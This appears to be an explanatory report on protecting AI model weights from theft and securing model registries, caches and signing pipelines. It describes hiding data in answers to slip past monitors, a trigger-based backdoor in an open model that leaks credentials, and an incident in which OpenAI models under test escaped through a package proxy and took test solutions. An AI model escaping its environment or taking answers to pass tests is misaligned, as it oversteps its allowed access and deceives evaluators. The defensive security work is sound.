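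A function that looks harmless can still leak the model's weights. If it returns one weight per call, a program could call it repeatedly until it has them all. With one byte per weight and a million calls a second, copying a terabyte would take less than 12 days. RAND also warns against letting engineers choose any formula they like for measuring the model's errors, because they could use the results to work out the weights.

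RAND's suggested public interface can return the model's scores for possible next tokens along with the text it generates. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered a model's exact final layer through an API alone. A developer that doesn't need to offer the scores would be safer withholding them.

### Limits on outbound data

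An intruder who reaches decrypted weights still has to get them out of the data centre. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. A software limit would be weaker, because an intruder who controlled the server might be able to switch it off.

The minimum time for a theft is:

time = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send, both at full size and after 16-fold compression.

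| Outbound limit | Full file | Compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |

The extra time helps only if someone is likely to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues give the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 10%, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 38% of the time, and one who needs 14 hours succeeds about 94% of the time.

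Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends partly on what the model produces. At 10 megabits a second, a service can send 108 gigabytes a day, enough for about 27 billion tokens of plain text at four bytes each. A service that generates video would need a much higher limit, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

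#### Compression

Hosts already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but a thief can compress them further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was only 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold if the original used 16 bits per weight.

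They also suggest that thieves could compress larger models 100 times or more, but the evidence for that is weaker. For a model with 70 billion weights, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which doesn't show that the repaired model would work. A developer choosing an outbound limit should still plan for more compression than hosts normally use.

#### Partial theft

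Limiting how much data each machine can send out does little if an intruder controls many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 megabits a second. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the total data leaving the site.

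Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. That is reasonable if all the weights are secret, but if a company has fine-tuned a public model and changed only 1% of its weights, the thief can download the rest. In a one-terabyte file, the secret part would be 10 gigabytes, which takes 2.2 hours to send at 10 megabits a second.

#### Slow leakage through ordinary answers

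A public model has to send answers to its users, and an intruder who controls the serving program can hide data in those answers by slightly changing their wording. Filters that look for strange text can miss this because the answers still read naturally.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers for hidden data on a separate, isolated server. A model normally chooses among likely words using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The checking server uses the same seed to work out which words the model should have chosen. Rounding can vary between runs, so the server has to allow some differences, and an intruder can still hide a little data in them. Checking an answer is cheaper than generating it because the server can process all its tokens at once.

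In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. If a service sends a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the check. Compressing the model sixteenfold would cut that time to less than two weeks. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which is a large difference for a service that checks millions of answers.

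Checking continuously also makes a false alarm more likely, because even a small chance of one adds up over many checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a method that keeps the total chance of any false alarm below a chosen level, however long the checks continue. Across four models, it quickly detected simulated attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token and went undetected for 250 responses. The method might catch them later, because it accumulates evidence across responses.

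At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or 28 answers of 300 tokens each. A thief who had already copied an encrypted weight file from a poorly guarded server might need only that key. Outbound limits therefore don't remove the need to keep keys in separate hardware.

Brown and colleagues also tested watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that help a developer trace a stolen copy. They found that watermarks added little overhead and were reasonably robust, but a watermark helps only after the theft.

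### What developers say and what outsiders can check

Many of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 believed that organizations had already adopted many of its measures, especially those from the lower levels. Some of these experts worked for AI developers, so they were well informed but not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that link a model's required protection to its abilities. RAND noted that such policies didn't yet include concrete security plans.

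More recent evidence covers only part of the problem. Google's pilots show that it can run a private model in an enclave, but not how it protects its stored checkpoints. The outside audits that OpenAI cites don't establish which of RAND's levels the company meets. One of Rinberg's co-authors works at Anthropic, which suggests the company is interested in checking answers for hidden data but doesn't show that it uses the method.

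Developers have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, since a full description would help an attacker. They could still let outsiders test those defences. RAND's SL2 requires an accredited outside company to try to break in. At SL3, an elite external team also gets access to the system's design and code, and tests for insider threats. A developer could publish who carried out the test, what they were allowed to try and whether they reached the weights, without revealing how its network is arranged.

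No company can currently be certified against RAND's 2024 security levels, because RAND presents them as guidance rather than a compliance scheme. RAND has separately studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors enforce security standards, as possible examples for AI.

### The cost of the strictest levels

The strongest measures slow down the people who build and repair models. RAND says SL4 sacrifices significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a public service. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected some of the necessary work to take years.

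Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. They argue that security standards for AI data centres should be "productivity-optimised" and easy to update. That is a sensible aim, because staff who can't do their work under a rule have a reason to look for ways around it.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a developer can't secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces make this choice easier, because hundreds of researchers could use a model while only a few people could copy it.

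Guarding some copies also disrupts work less than guarding others. Researchers may need the current model all day, but few people are likely to need an old checkpoint or a backup. A developer could move those copies to an isolated network, or delete the ones it no longer needs, without slowing most of its staff.

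## How are registries and download caches secured?

A developer can move an old checkpoint to an isolated network, but a machine that runs a model has to get the weights from somewhere. It usually also needs software packages and, for a test, the questions. Automated systems run this work as jobs. A job is a single run of a program, such as a nightly test. Most jobs get their files from shared systems that keep copies, because downloading everything from the internet each time would be slow.

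### What happens when a job asks for a file

A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a public service where developers publish weights and datasets. A package proxy is an internal server that fetches software packages from outside, keeps copies and serves them to machines without direct internet access. Some proxies also handle model files. A local download cache is a folder on the machine or on a disk that several machines share.

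Suppose a job asks for the version of a model labelled "main":

1. Lookup: the download program searches the local cache, then asks the proxy, which searches its own storage.
2. Fetch: if neither has the file, the proxy downloads it from the hub, using the proxy's own account.
3. Store: the proxy and the local cache each save a copy.
4. Serve: the job reads the local copy. Later jobs that ask for "main" get a stored copy too.

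The publisher can attach the label "main" to new weights at any time, so two jobs that download "main" a week apart may run different models.

Sharing one copy also spreads mistakes. If the proxy stores a tampered file on Monday morning and 200 jobs a day use it, 600 jobs will have run it by Thursday morning.

A shared copy can also expose private files. When the proxy fetches a private file, the hub checks the proxy's account. If the proxy doesn't then check each job's permissions, any job that requests the file by name can read it. Credentials can leak too, because some download tools save the user's login token beside the cached files, where every job with access to the folder can read it.

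### Protecting one pipeline

Suppose an evaluator tests an open model with 70 billion weights every night on a rented cluster. Each job needs 140 gigabytes of weights from a hub, some Python packages and a private file of questions. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) measured how long it takes to deliver a 140-gigabyte file on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines.

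| What the machine does with a 140 GB model | Time |
|---|---|
| Starts from a copy it already has | 11.7 seconds |
| Downloads the model again from ordinary storage | 41 minutes |
| Fetches it for the first time in a cacheable package | 76 minutes |
| Downloads it and computes its hash on the way | 37 minutes |
| Downloads it, then reads it again to compute the hash | 57 minutes |

The first three times include everything up to the model server's first answer, while the last two cover only downloading and hashing. The test machine had a slow disk, so the ratios are more useful than the minutes. Kliukovkin wrote the software behind the fastest method, but he published the raw data so others can check the comparison.

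#### Pinned hashes

The evaluator can write the expected hash of each file into the job's settings, and the job rejects any file that doesn't match. This catches corrupted downloads, labels that have moved to new weights, and files that an intruder replaced after the evaluator recorded the hash. Computing the hash during the download adds almost no time, but a separate pass adds about 20 minutes. Someone has to approve new hashes for every update.

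Kubernetes can apply security rules before a job starts, but in ordinary downloads from a hub it can check only the file's name at that stage, because the contents arrive later. Kliukovkin concludes that the download program has to check the contents in such cases, and he has proposed adding this to KServe, an open-source platform for serving models. His design stops the job if the checking program crashes or a signature is missing, because otherwise an intruder who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. He accepts that the same intruder could stop every job by damaging the files.

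#### Signed models

The evaluator still needs a trustworthy source for the first hash. Hashes on the hub's page don't help much if an intruder can change the page along with the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes model signing, in which the publisher's software lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest and signs it. An intruder can replace the files and the manifest but can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's key or signing account.

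Publishers can sign models without keeping a long-lived signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates tied to the identity of one automated job and valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signing, so a publisher can spot signings it didn't make.

A model's signature remains valid after the model is outdated, so an intruder could bring back an old version with a known flaw unless the job also checks the model's name and version. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that a file uploaded to two registries carries the same signature in both, so the signature doesn't show which registry delivered it. A proxy that offers internal and public packages at one address should therefore have a fixed source for each package name.

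Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but leaves the templates and configuration files unsigned. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents the attack, but the paper finds this practice rare on open model hubs.

#### Separate caches and read-only access

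The evaluator can keep public weights and packages in a shared cache and put the private questions in one that only the test jobs can read. Other customers' jobs then can't find the questions by requesting the right name. The separate cache needs little storage because a question file is small. Separating private weights takes more storage. If ten projects each kept their own copy of a 140-gigabyte model, they would need 1.4 terabytes.

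Jobs should be able to read the shared cache but not write to it. Otherwise, one compromised job could replace a file that hundreds of others use. A separate program adds new files after checking them, and a job that needs to modify a model has to make its own copy.

Read-only access doesn't fully protect a file after it has been checked. In Kliukovkin's design, the model server can't change the weights, but another program running alongside it might. If only the model server restarts, it loads the same copy without a new check.

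#### Credentials for one job

When a job starts, an identity service can give it a credential that opens only the files the job needs and expires soon afterwards. Such a credential would be much less useful to a thief than the long-lived ones exposed in the LiteLLM compromise.

These credentials make jobs depend on the identity service, so an outage there stops new work. They also have to last long enough for the download, since a 15-minute credential could expire partway through a 37-minute transfer unless the program can renew it. Malicious code inside the job can still use the credential immediately.

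#### Expiry

The evaluator can delete the question file from the local cache and the proxy when each run ends, so that later intruders don't find it. The file is small, so the next job can fetch it again almost instantly. The public weights can stay, since anyone can download them.

Expiry causes much longer delays for private weights. On Kliukovkin's machine, deleting the cached package after each run would increase the startup time from 12 seconds to 76 minutes. A developer could instead delete the copy after a series of tests and rely on encryption and access control until then.

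#### Mirrors filled in advance

A mirror is an internal copy of selected files from a hub or registry. One machine with internet access downloads the files, checks their hashes and signatures, and passes them to the mirror. The machines that run the model can reach the mirror but nothing outside. A bad version published later can't reach them until someone copies it to the mirror, and a malicious package can't use the download route to send the test questions out.

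The drawback is that security fixes are also delayed until someone copies them in, and a job fails if it needs a file that nobody anticipated. Verifying signatures takes more preparation too, because Sigstore's usual method contacts public services. Kliukovkin's design therefore gives sites without internet access their own keys or certificates.

The transfer is also a convenient place to enforce other rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes carrying everything to an offline cluster as one signed file. The cluster then rejected a validly signed model because the model's licence broke the cluster's rules.

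### Why an unchanged file may still be unsafe

A matching hash proves that a file is the one the evaluator chose, but a file that was harmful from the start will also match. Signatures have a similar limit, because their guarantee assumes that nobody had compromised the systems that trained the model (Google, 2025).

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pinning the altered model's hash would only have ensured that every job received the same backdoored model.

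The file format can be dangerous too. A file in Pickle, an older format for models, can run code as soon as a program loads it. The Safetensors format prevents this, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), which took over the project in April. Safetensors doesn't remove a backdoor that someone has trained into the weights.

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open models that advises companies to establish where a file came from before testing how it behaves. They recommend using signatures to confirm that the file matches the original, and recording any unsigned model as an open risk. Checking the origin first makes sense because a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may never set it off. A signature identifies the publisher, but the company still has to decide whether to trust that publisher. The guidance also recommends watching for changes to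 the repositories that distribute a model. A pinned hash would block those changes but wouldn't show why they were made.

### How widely publishers sign models

Common standards for signing models are fairly new. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents one written by people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, among others. NVIDIA signs all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue. IBM signs models in its Granite family, and OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

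Open hubs are further behind. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and that many repositories offer limited cryptographic evidence of origin. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. That figure predates the new standard and measures signatures on repository edits rather than on models, so it isn't an estimate of how many models are signed today.

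A signature protects users only if they check it, and checking is still largely manual. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate with separate commands, then run a verification tool. IBM's *Signature verification* also leaves the user to run the check. People in a hurry will probably skip the check, so a company is better off building it into its mirror.

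#### Compressed copies

Many people download a model that someone other than its original developer has compressed, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but that wouldn't prove that it was made faithfully from the original weights.

An outsider could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the format has no place to record how the compression program was built. The original weights and other input data appeared to be available for as many as 148 of the repositories.

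The missing details can be small. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied the exact compression settings for each part of the model and one setting of the compiler, the tool that builds the program, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC-type processors. Turning off one rounding shortcut made different machines produce matching files in most of their tests, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked. Publishers could therefore make many compressed models verifiable with little effort. Until they do, an evaluator can compress the signed weights itself and pin the hash of the result.

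### Keeping answers away from shared systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped through an internal package proxy and took test solutions stored at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

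Keeping the solutions secret depended on which systems could reach the file and whether it was readable once they did. Hashes and signatures wouldn't have protected the solutions, because they only detect changes, and reading a file doesn't change it.

A shared proxy or cache is part of the security boundary. A proxy that fetches files on request must accept requests from isolated machines and connect to the outside. Like a firewall, it needs to be updated promptly, monitored and given restricted permissions, and limits on outbound data should apply to it too. A mirror filled in advance is safer for a high-risk test because it doesn't need a live outside connection.

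Test answers shouldn't be readable on a general-purpose host, because its staff, software and service accounts need broad access to store and process files for many people. The evaluator can keep the answers on its own scoring machine, as it would when testing a hosted model, and encrypt any online backup with a key stored elsewhere.
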